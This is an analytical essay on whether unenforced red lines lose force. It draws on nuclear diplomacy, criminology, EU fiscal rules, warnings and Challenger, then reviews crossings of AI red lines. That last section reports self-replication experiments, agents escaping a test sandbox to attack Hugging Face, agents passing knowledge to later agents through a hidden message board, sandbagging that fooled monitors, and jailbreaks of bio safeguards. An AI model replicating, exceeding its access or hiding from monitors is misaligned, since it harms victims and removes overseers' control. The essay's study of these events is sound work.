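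By 2025 the balance of power had shifted. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, in 2024, and had damaged Iran's air defences that October. It also had an American president willing to join in. This fits Press's emphasis on power and interests better than the view that a threat, once ignored, permanently loses its credibility.

But enforcing a red line years late does not achieve its main purpose. The threat was meant to keep Iran from accumulating the uranium, which Iran did anyway. After the strikes in June, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and in the following months inspectors could not verify where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was. The war in 2026 is harder still to count as enforcement of Netanyahu's line, because there were other motives for it, including Trump's unkept promise to Iranian protesters.

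### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

In February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who got in Russia's way would face consequences never seen in their history. A few days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. More warnings followed as Ukraine's allies considered sending it new kinds of weapons. The table draws on accounts of the period up to October 2024 from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, and The Cipher Brief, an American security news site.

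| Russian warning | What Ukraine and its allies did | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022: "consequences" for interference, and nuclear forces on alert | Dropped a plan to send Polish MiG-29 jets, then sent some in spring 2023 | No attack on Poland |
| Late May 2022: long-range systems would be "intolerable" | Sent American HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022 | No attack on the suppliers |
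| 21 September 2022: "all defense methods" to protect Russian territory, including newly annexed regions | Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November and hit bomber bases inside Russia in December | No nuclear strike |
| Early 2023: advanced weapons would be an "unacceptable escalation" | Sent tanks and Patriot air defences in 2023, American ATACMS missiles that October, and F-16 jets in summer 2024 | Announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus |
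| The September 2022 warning still stood | Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and took nearly 400 square miles | Sent significant forces several weeks later |
| September 2024: letting Ukraine fire Western missiles deep into Russia would put NATO at war, and a revised nuclear doctrine | The United States gave permission in November 2024 | Fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro |

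Many Western officials think the warnings lost their force. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had crossed every Russian line and the threat had proved hollow. Some Russians agreed. Igor Korotchenko, a military analyst on state television, complained that the West no longer respected any red lines, and an adviser to the Kremlin described the revised doctrine as an attempt to restore Western governments' lost fear. These are among the clearest statements of the erosion effect from the Russian side, but both men wanted tougher threats and so had an interest in calling the old ones weak.

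Yet the warnings may have worked by slowing the deliveries. Ralph Goff, a former CIA operations chief, said Putin had achieved "red-line dominance" because the West kept believing him, even though he did nothing when Ukraine crossed his lines. F-16s reached Ukraine some 29 months after the invasion, and permission to fire deep into Russia came after almost 33 months. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian nuclear specialist, wrote for PONARS Eurasia in 2023 that the weapons Ukraine got at first were meant for survival more than victory. A year's delay could help Russia considerably, even if its threat turned out to be empty.

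Fear was only one reason for the delay in sending weapons to Ukraine. Pilots also needed training, and the United States wanted to keep some of its missiles. The dates cannot show whether each warning caused a shorter delay than the last, because the weapons under discussion became more powerful as the war went on. Russia's warnings most likely gained it time but made it less credible.

Russia kept more credibility on some red lines than on others. As of October 2024, the United States and its allies had never seriously considered attacking Russia directly or shooting down its aircraft over Ukraine, and had sent no troops to fight. Sinovets thinks it unlikely that the West has crossed Russia's real red lines, because Russia would have escalated if it had. This comes close to defining a real line as one that Russia enforces, and by that definition no real line could ever lose credibility.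 Her distinction between real lines and others is more useful if it is based on what is at stake. Russia would have much more reason to fight over a NATO attack than over another shipment of missiles, and Western governments could see that without studying how often it had bluffed.

In October 2022 the American government also set a red line for Russia, warning that the United States, Britain and France would attack it with conventional weapons if it used nuclear ones in Ukraine. Later that autumn Putin ruled out a nuclear strike. China and India had also warned Russia that they would withdraw their support, according to Petraeus, so the American threat may not have been decisive.

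Russia's years of nuclear threats lost force with foreign governments, but they do not appear to have weakened the taboo among Russians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a survey experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco that found no significant change since before the invasion in Russian support for using nuclear weapons against NATO. They suggest that Russians had grown more used to the idea but also more afraid of retaliation, and that these effects may have cancelled out.

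### What arms control adds

Unlike a leader's warning, an arms control agreement defines in advance what is forbidden. For IAEA inspectors, a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might need. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The bomber rule was crude, but both sides could apply it and get the same count.

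Agreements can also give outsiders the right to inspect. New START, for example, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. When Iran exceeded the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in July 2019, inspectors confirmed it within days. In Syria, by contrast, governments argued for months about whether anyone had used gas.

Some agreements add a body that can rule on a breach. The IAEA's 35-country board can declare that a state has broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993. It found Iran in breach in 2005 and again on 12 June 2025, when the vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions. A ruling makes it harder for a government to claim that the facts are in doubt, and each government knows that the others have heard the same finding.

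Such a finding can matter even without force. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the breach for years, while the United States kept raising it and made further arms control depend on resolving it. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar was a clear violation, and the government agreed to take it down. The line survived six years of non-compliance because the rule was specific, the radar was too big to hide, and the Soviet Union wanted new agreements.

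But none of these arrangements can make a powerful state respond. After North Korea left the NPT in 2003, the IAEA reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested missiles in July 2006. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. American and Russian treaties left disputes to joint commissions, where each side could complain about the other. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that a 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it, nobody had the authority to settle the matter, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

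Sometimes the enforcer breaks the arrangement. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restored its sanctions after the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Deterrence depends on a promise not to punish compliance as well as a threat, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. Inspection also lasts only as long as both sides allow it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and when the treaty expired three years later, no agreement limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

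## Do rules and warnings outside war lose force when breaches go unpunished?

Nuclear crises are too rare for anyone to compare many punished breaches with many unpunished ones. But people skip probation appointments, drop litter and ignore storm warnings every day, so researchers can count how often they do so and sometimes randomly choose who faces a penalty. These studies bear on four ways that ignoring one line might weaken the next: doubts about the enforcer, changed ideas of what is normal, weaker responses to warnings and the habit of breaking one's own promises.

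### Being caught and being punished

In 1764 the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its cruelty. Nagin reviews the modern research in *Deterrence* and reaches a narrower conclusion, that the certainty of being caught deters crime and the severity of the punishment matters much less.

The evidence that harsher sentences do little to deter crime comes from places where sentences suddenly increase. Young people in Florida face much tougher courts from their 18th birthday, but a study of individual criminal records found hardly any drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California introduced a sentence of 25 years or more for a third serious conviction. People who already had two had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one.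 Nagin considers that effect moderate and thinks the cost of achieving it probably far exceeded the benefit.

Changes in policing affect crime more. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols do little to prevent, rose less. On four occasions in 2002 and 2003, terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., increased the number of police on the streets by perhaps half, and crime fell. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at a city's worst spots for crime cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent.

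The chance of punishment, $p$ in the deterrence inequality, is a product of several chances:

$$p = P(\text{caught}) \times P(\text{prosecuted}) \times P(\text{convicted}) \times P(\text{punished})$$

where each chance assumes that the previous step has happened. On paper, halving any of them halves $p$. But Nagin points out that people need not react equally to each, and that the evidence is almost entirely about the first. The policing studies do not test whether it deters anyone to imprison more of the people whom the police have already caught.

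This limits how much criminology can support the erosion argument. An ignored AI red line often fails after the breach is detected, when everyone knows that a company has released the model but nobody acts.

A study from Cincinnati comes closer. A police officer killed an unarmed Black suspect there in 2001. Riots and a federal investigation followed, and officers began making fewer arrests for minor offences. Crime rose substantially. The officers were still on duty, so would-be offenders may have learned that the police would let offences go unpunished, though they may also have met fewer police.

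Another experiment dealt with people who had not paid court fines. The court already knew who they were. The imminent threat of a short jail term made many more of them pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that the certainty of being caught deters only when something unpleasant follows.

Being caught is sometimes punishment enough. Someone who is arrested can lose a job or the respect of friends even if the case goes no further. A developer publicly found to have broken a safety promise might similarly lose staff or customers without being fined.

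The Washington results also suggest that deterrence can recover quickly. Crime fell whenever the extra police arrived, even though enforcement had been lighter the week before. This may apply less to AI companies, because a company planning next year's model has to guess what a regulator will do, while a thief can see a patrol car.

### Small, certain penalties

Probation lets convicted offenders stay out of prison if they keep to conditions such as avoiding drugs. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) write in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* that officers in the United States typically tested for drugs too rarely, got the results too slowly and seldom imposed a penalty. Many violations therefore went unpunished before one suddenly brought a penalty, which could be months or years in prison.

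In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, started a probation programme called HOPE with about three dozen offenders. Under the programme, a judge warned probationers in open court that every violation would have consequences. Anyone who failed a drug test or missed an appointment went to jail, usually for a few days, and repeat violators stayed longer.

Hawken and Kleiman then ran a randomised trial with 493 probationers, 330 of them assigned to HOPE, and followed them for a year. HOPE probationers missed 9 per cent of their appointments on average, against 23 per cent under ordinary probation, and failed 13 per cent of their drug tests, against 46 per cent. They were also arrested less than half as often. Judges in the wider programme gave jail terms of different lengths, but the length made no difference to how often people broke the rules again.

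By January 2015, 28 American states had similar programmes. The US Justice Department paid for a larger trial in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The trial randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, found almost none of the original reduction in crime.

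| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE | Hawaii: ordinary probation | Four counties: HOPE | Four counties: ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

Poor execution explains little, because the four counties followed most of the model. They struggled to hold hearings within three days of a violation, but about three-quarters of violators had a hearing within a week.

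The comparison group may explain more, because ordinary probation in two of the counties already had revocation rates of only 9 and 13 per cent, which left little room for improvement. In one county, officers running ordinary probation could impose short jail stays on their own authority, so their probationers already faced some of what HOPE was supposed to add. Alm has also said that he meant the penalties to support a strong rehabilitation programme. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the federal description of HOPE did not mention such a programme, and that the four probation offices already assessed people's needs and referred them to treatment.

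The first results may also have overstated HOPE's effect. A longer follow-up in Hawaii found that 42 per cent of HOPE probationers faced a new charge, compared with 47 per cent of the others, a gap that could have been due to chance. The difference in revocations lasted, at 13 per cent for HOPE probationers and 27 per cent for the others. *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* summarises a separate trial of 400 high-risk probationers in Delaware, which found little difference in arrests or imprisonment. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's guide to what works, rates the four-county programme "Ineffective", though it records fewer arrests among HOPE probationers in Arkansas and Texas.

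Penalties that were certain to follow a breach changed the conduct that officers monitored. In the four counties, as in Hawaii, HOPE probationers missed fewer visits to their officers, and fewer tested positive in the researchers' own drug tests. But this did not lead to fewer crimes in general. If ignoring one rule weakened people's respect for others, strictly enforcing it might strengthen that respect, but there is little sign of that here. The trial was not designed to test this idea, and most of its subjects had been arrested several times before it began.

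### Does rule-breaking spread?

The broken windows theory, which two American social scientists published in 1982, holds that visible disorder such as graffiti encourages more disorder and petty crime. In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) tested it on unsuspecting passers-by in the Dutch city of Groningen. In each experiment they made it look as if people had broken one rule, then counted how many passers-by broke a different one.

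| Sign of rule-breaking | What the researchers counted | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti next to a notice forbidding it | Dropping a flyer left on one's bicycle | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence against police orders | Squeezing through a forbidden gap in the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Dropping a flyer left on one's car | 30% | 58% |
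| The sound of illegal firecrackers | Dropping a flyer left on one's bicycle | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a postbox | Stealing an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a postbox | Stealing the same envelope | 13% | 25% |

Keizer and colleagues argue that signs of rule-breaking weaken people's wish to behave properly, so convenience or greed takes over. They don't think people were simply guessing that they would get away with it, because the Groningen police tolerated littering but not theft, so litter on the ground was no guide to the risk of being punished for stealing. If they are right, ignoring one AI red line could make developers more willing to break unrelated ones, even when they fear the regulator as much as before.

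But the theft results come from small samples. About 9 of 71 passers-by took the envelope from the clean postbox and about 16 of 60 took it from the one with graffiti. The same 71 people were also the comparison group in the litter experiment. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) lists wider faults in the studies. Observers could see which condition they were recording, which may have biased them, nobody checked whether two observers would score the same behaviour alike, and repeated testing made a false positive more likely.

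Larger studies have found weaker effects. Volker (2017) repeated and extended the work with 84 experiments on 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods, and concluded that signs of disorder affect behaviour less than researchers first thought. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, left letters containing a visible five-dollar note near postboxes in six Seattle neighbourhoods. The experiment covered 2,786 passers-by and did not reproduce the Dutch result for theft, but graffiti and rubbish did make people less likely to post the letter for a stranger.

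Lanfear's result suggests that when people see a rule being broken, those who would never break it themselves may stop defending it. If an AI red line depends on scientists and employees objecting to breaches, this might weaken it more than imitation by other companies would.

Evidence from real neighbourhoods is harder to interpret. A review described in Scholars Strategy Network's *How Broken Windows Do —and Do Not* found that many studies had ignored poverty, which can produce both disorder and crime. Much of the strongest support came from surveys that asked the same people about disorder and their own experiences, so a gloomy respondent would report more disorder and worse experiences.

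### Europe's 3 per cent limit

Governments that adopt the euro promise to keep their budget deficit, the gap between what they spend and what they raise, within 3 per cent of national income. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports governments that exceed the limit, and the member states' finance ministers decide what to do. The process can end in a fine.

France and Germany both exceeded the limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the Commission asked ministers to move both countries a step closer to sanctions, but the ministers declined and put the procedures on hold. The European Court of Justice annulled that suspension in July 2004 but did not require ministers to take the next step. The following year governments rewrote the rules to allow more excuses and longer deadlines, so this case involves a loosened rule as well as unpunished breaches.

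Germany's deficit then fell from about 4 per cent in 2003 to below 2 per cent in 2006, and its budget was close to balance in 2007. France's deficit was below 3 per cent by 2006. A simple version of the erosion argument would have predicted larger deficits in these years. Deficits did rise sharply after the financial crisis, and by 2011 the EU had open procedures against 24 of its 27 members.

The business cycle explains most of this. Tax receipts rise in a boom and fall in a recession, while spending on the unemployed does the reverse, so governments can comply in good years without trying and fail in bad ones despite painful cuts. Comparing one boom with another is fairer. The euro area's combined deficit was around 1 per cent of national income or less in 2000, before the suspension, and again in 2007 and 2019, after it. Compliance during booms therefore shows no obvious decline, though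 governments had other reasons to borrow less, including pressure from lenders.

The EU's deficit fines did lose credibility. In 2011 the EU tried to prevent a repeat of 2003 by making penalties take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against them. The first serious test came in 2016, after Spain and Portugal had missed their targets, with deficits of about 5 and 4 per cent in 2015. They faced fines of up to 0.2 per cent of national income, but the Commission proposed setting the fines at zero, and ministers agreed. The reform had made it harder for ministers to block fines, but the Commission could still be lenient. Portugal's deficit was below 3 per cent that same year and Spain's by 2018, both during economic recoveries.

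Between 1999 and 2024 the EU never fined a country for an excessive deficit, yet finance ministers kept planning budgets around the limit of 3 per cent of GDP. In 2018 the IMF economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that the limit had led to more deficits close to 3 per cent, and fewer very large deficits or surpluses, than they would otherwise have expected. A limit can evidently remain a useful target after people stop expecting fines. It helped that the EU published deficits every year on common definitions, although Greece hid much of its deficit by misreporting it.

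### False alarms and ignored alarms

The fable of the boy who cried wolf applies the erosion argument to warnings, since false alarms lead the villagers to ignore a real one. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area warned. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with higher and lower false-alarm rates. After controlling for tornado strength and other factors, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

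These are large effects on what happened to people in real storms. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anybody ignored a warning, and places with more false alarms may also have differed in ways that their data did not capture.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants used a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, and faced a heavy penalty if they left the roads untreated and ice formed. People whose computer gave more false alarms trusted it less and followed its advice less often. The effect was modest, and a small reduction in false alarms made no reliable difference. Telling people the probability of frost had a clearer effect, improving their decisions.

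Other researchers have found little or no sign of the effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders but came ashore elsewhere. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the next time. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published surveys of 4,162 people in the American south-east. Respondents generally thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and the actual share of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they said they would take shelter.

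Even strong evidence of a cry-wolf effect would not quite support Manheim's worry, because that effect comes from false alarms, after which people learn that the warning was wrong. When people ignore a correct warning, what they learn depends on what they see next. If the river passes the mark and floods the village, the survivors may leave sooner next time. If they see their neighbours stay home unharmed, they may stay home next time too.

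AI thresholds can fall between these cases. A correct report that a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen will look like a false alarm to a newspaper reader if no attack follows. The tornado research applies to such warnings, but much less to an alarm that people believed and still ignored.

### How NASA came to accept the damage

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traced how NASA and the booster manufacturer had come to accept damage to those rings.

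The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, ran tests and concluded that the ring would have sealed even if it had lost much more material. They therefore accepted the erosion as a risk, and came to regard similar damage on the next flights as normal. In January 1985, after a cold night, soot got past a first ring, and in April gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA formally made the problem a reason not to launch, but then waived the restriction for each later flight.

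Officials based this confidence on what they called a safety factor of three, because erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something had gone wrong.

Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, NASA's managers followed the agency's procedures, recorded their reasons and did not knowingly break rules for the sake of the schedule. Each time, they compared the latest damage with the damage they had last accepted, rather than with the original design. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the booster company argued against flying in colder weather than on any previous flight. NASA officials asked for proof that the cold was dangerous. The engineers could not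 give it, and their own managers overruled them.

The gambler who plays past his limit knows he has broken his promise, but NASA's managers believed they were still within a safe limit, because each review had moved the limit to include the latest damage. An AI company could do the same, without anyone acting in bad faith, by treating its last model's test results as the baseline for its next one.

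Vaughan chose this case because it ended in disaster, which weakens it as evidence. Engineers constantly find small departures from a design, study them and rightly decide that they do not matter, but those decisions are rarely written about. Measuring how dangerous the habit is would require following many organisations that had relaxed a limit, along with similar ones that had not. NASA had a second case in 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after foam insulation struck its wing. Managers had grown used to foam strikes on earlier flights. But both accidents could also have resulted from pressures that NASA was under throughout, as Yudkowsky's law of continued failure would suggest.

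### Which mechanisms have good evidence?

The best evidence is on how enforcement affects compliance, and it is stronger for detection than for punishment. Randomised experiments and sudden changes in policing both show that people break more rules when they are less likely to be caught. There is only moderate support for the claim that a widely known, unpunished breach weakens the next rule, and Europe's deficits show that a limit can still have force when its penalties no longer do.

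There is reasonable evidence that visible rule-breaking can change how strangers behave in the street, but the effect looks smaller than it did in 2008 and may not extend to serious offences. The evidence that false alarms dull people's response is mixed, and hardly anyone has measured the effect of ignoring true alarms. The evidence is weakest for self-imposed limits, since it consists mostly of detailed histories of failure without comparison cases. This gap matters for AI because companies have drawn many of the red lines for themselves.

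## Which proposed AI red lines have been crossed, and what followed?

Manheim published his inventory of crossed red lines in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a long task with little human direction. His list includes autonomous replication, help with chemical weapons and independent action online. He writes that people who proposed red lines once wanted to prevent independent action online, and that developers now sell it as a product. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which exposed more than a million credentials and the email addresses of over 6,000 owners.

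The Beijing statement of March 2024 also covers replication and weapons, and adds cyberattacks and deceiving overseers. Whether AI systems have crossed these four lines often depends on how one interprets a word or two.

### Replication

IDAIS's Beijing statement ruled out any system that can copy or upgrade itself without both human approval and human help. Nine months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, two models anyone can download, had crossed this line. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on the same machine, and did not intervene. They counted a trial as a success only if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end.

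Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five, sometimes after more than 30 steps. Neither model refused. Among the failures, one system shut down the program that was running its own model, and in three trials Llama failed to identify what a copy needed. With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent. But the red line concerns what a system is able to do, and one clear success shows that.

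OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own models posed little risk of replicating. Pan and colleagues chose weaker models because they could install them completely on their own computers. A copy of a system that relied on OpenAI's servers would have stopped working as soon as OpenAI switched those servers off. The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), again claimed that AI systems could replicate themselves and pointed out that earlier evaluations had tested only parts of the replication process.

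#### Does it count?

Sceptics replied that copying files and starting a program is easy for software that can type commands, and that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. Nobody in the experiment tried to stop the copying. METR's definition of autonomous replication also requires the model to earn money and use it to obtain computing power.

The researchers had also told the systems to replicate, which looks like the "explicit human approval" in the Beijing statement. But the statement requires assistance as well as approval, and the researchers gave no help once a trial had begun. So the systems crossed the line on a literal reading, unless the software connecting them to the computer counts as assistance.

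In a further test, the researchers added code instructing a system to replicate when it received a shutdown signal. The original stopped and a copy remained. Because a person wrote that instruction, the result shows how someone could misuse a model but is not evidence that the model wanted to survive.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which defines self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt. The Fudan systems did not meet that definition. The institute also studies what a model would need to spread across the internet. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the process into four stages: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on another computer, and staying there. They found that five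 leading models posed no credible threat but could do many of the component tasks.

Models then improved quickly. On 11 of the institute's 20 sets of replication tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. A model would have to get through every stage without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and success at one did not affect the next, it would complete the sequence only

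$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

or 13 per cent of the time. The institute thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that it had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

Manheim thinks this line was crossed long ago. He cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of autonomy. But those tests measured the ability to do AI research, and a model can be good at research without being able to survive on stolen computers.

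#### Stronger claims in 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reported that models had broken into test computers and installed working copies of themselves, with success rates as high as 81 per cent. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said the test computers were "like soft jelly" compared with a monitored company network. He said that sending 100 gigabytes across such a network for every new copy would attract attention. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also thought that the size of large models made the threat impractical for now.

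Smaller models would weaken that objection. In October 2026 Anthropic researchers warned that small AI models might be months away from being able to replicate on cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In their main experiment, one model completed the copying process on all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. But the devices required no login, and the model directing the process ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said the experiments showed no self-replication at all, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The Anthropic researchers had published both limitations and called their timing a rough estimate.

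Nearly two years after the Fudan paper, experts were still arguing about what counts as replication. No government or developer is known to have halted anything because of that paper. OpenAI has since reclassified replication as a research topic that would not block a model's release, according to the website Live in the Future.

### Help with weapons

Under the Beijing line on weapons, no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Applying this line requires deciding how much help is substantial and what people could have done with only a search engine and a textbook.

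Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have put extra safeguards on their strongest models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that the models had crossed the red line.

AISI offers more direct evidence. It asked models what had gone wrong in biology and chemistry experiments and compared their answers with human experts' answers. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did. By mid-2025 models could also give better advice than experts from photographs of laboratory work. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But the keenest novices may have both asked more questions and worked harder, so this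 correlation does not show how much the model helped.

A better test is to randomly assign novices to work with or without a model and compare how far they get in a laboratory. Hong and others published such a trial in February 2026 and found no significant uplift from models released by mid-2025. This does not contradict the written tests, because a novice can read excellent advice and still fail to carry it out.

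"No significant uplift" means that the trial could not distinguish any benefit from chance. It could have missed a small benefit, which might matter if many people tried. Developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of those. So there is good evidence that mid-2025 models could answer hard laboratory questions, but not that they had substantially increased what a novice could do.

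Manheim complains that companies concentrate on biology and hardly count chemical weapons. When he made the point on LessWrong, a commenter replied that advice was never the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had spent about 30 million dollars on its factory, and leaks there injured its own technicians. Manheim answered that small groups could afford the equipment and that models were good at the planning involved, but neither he nor the commenter had a trial to cite.

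After these warnings, companies strengthened their safeguards and kept releasing models. AISI specialists acting as attackers needed ten minutes to get one system to answer forbidden biology questions, and more than seven hours to do the same with another released six months later. They got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

### Cyberattack

According to the Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". In late 2025, AI systems seemed some way from crossing this line. AISI found that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9 per cent in late 2023, but still struggled with realistic multi-step attacks.

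In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview that could find thousands of security flaws. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but did not specify the concern, so it is unclear whether it was enforcing a limit on hacking ability.

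Then, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whose website lets people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion lasting about two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, based on NBC News. Hugging Face said that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

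OpenAI acknowledged what had happened, and nobody seriously disputes that the agents chose and carried out the attack themselves, but it is less clear that the harm was serious enough to cross the Beijing line. Test answers and five datasets are not obviously a serious financial loss, and the Beijing statement does not explain what harm would be equivalent. A strict reader could conclude that the clearest AI cyberattack so far fell short of the line. Senators and prosecutors responded without waiting for that question to be settled.

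OpenAI then reviewed what its other agents had been doing. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. If so, the public could react to only about a third of them. The rest were not ignored in the usual sense, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about them.

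### Deceiving the overseers

The Beijing line on deception forbids a system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. One form of deception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. AISI found that models, even older ones, can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. Its researchers had not caught a model sandbagging during a test without being told to.

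A clean result means little if the test is poor at catching deception. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and that testers would catch it 90 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If they would catch it only 10 per cent of the time, finding nothing leaves the chance at

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.09$$

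so they have learned almost nothing. The institute's own detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a complicated task than on small ones.

Evidence of other kinds of concealment grew in 2026. METR studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used their unreleased models. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, it concluded that AI models now had the means, motive and opportunity to run small "rogue deployments", in which they pursue goals of their own. According to a Los Angeles Times column, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had used a hidden message board to pass what they knew to later agents. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted in the column, said researchers had been testing models one at a time and had no method for testing groups that cooperate.

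In October 2026, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. The red line specifies a system that consistently misleads its overseers, and none of this shows one. Such a system would leave little evidence, which makes this line the hardest of the four to enforce.

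| Red line | Strongest evidence of a crossing | Main doubt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Models made running copies of themselves in experiments by Pan and colleagues and Air and colleagues | People told the models to do it, in easy conditions | More testing and arguments over definitions |
| Weapons | Models beat experts at diagnosing failed experiments, according to AISI | A randomised trial found no significant help to novices | Stronger safeguards, but more releases |
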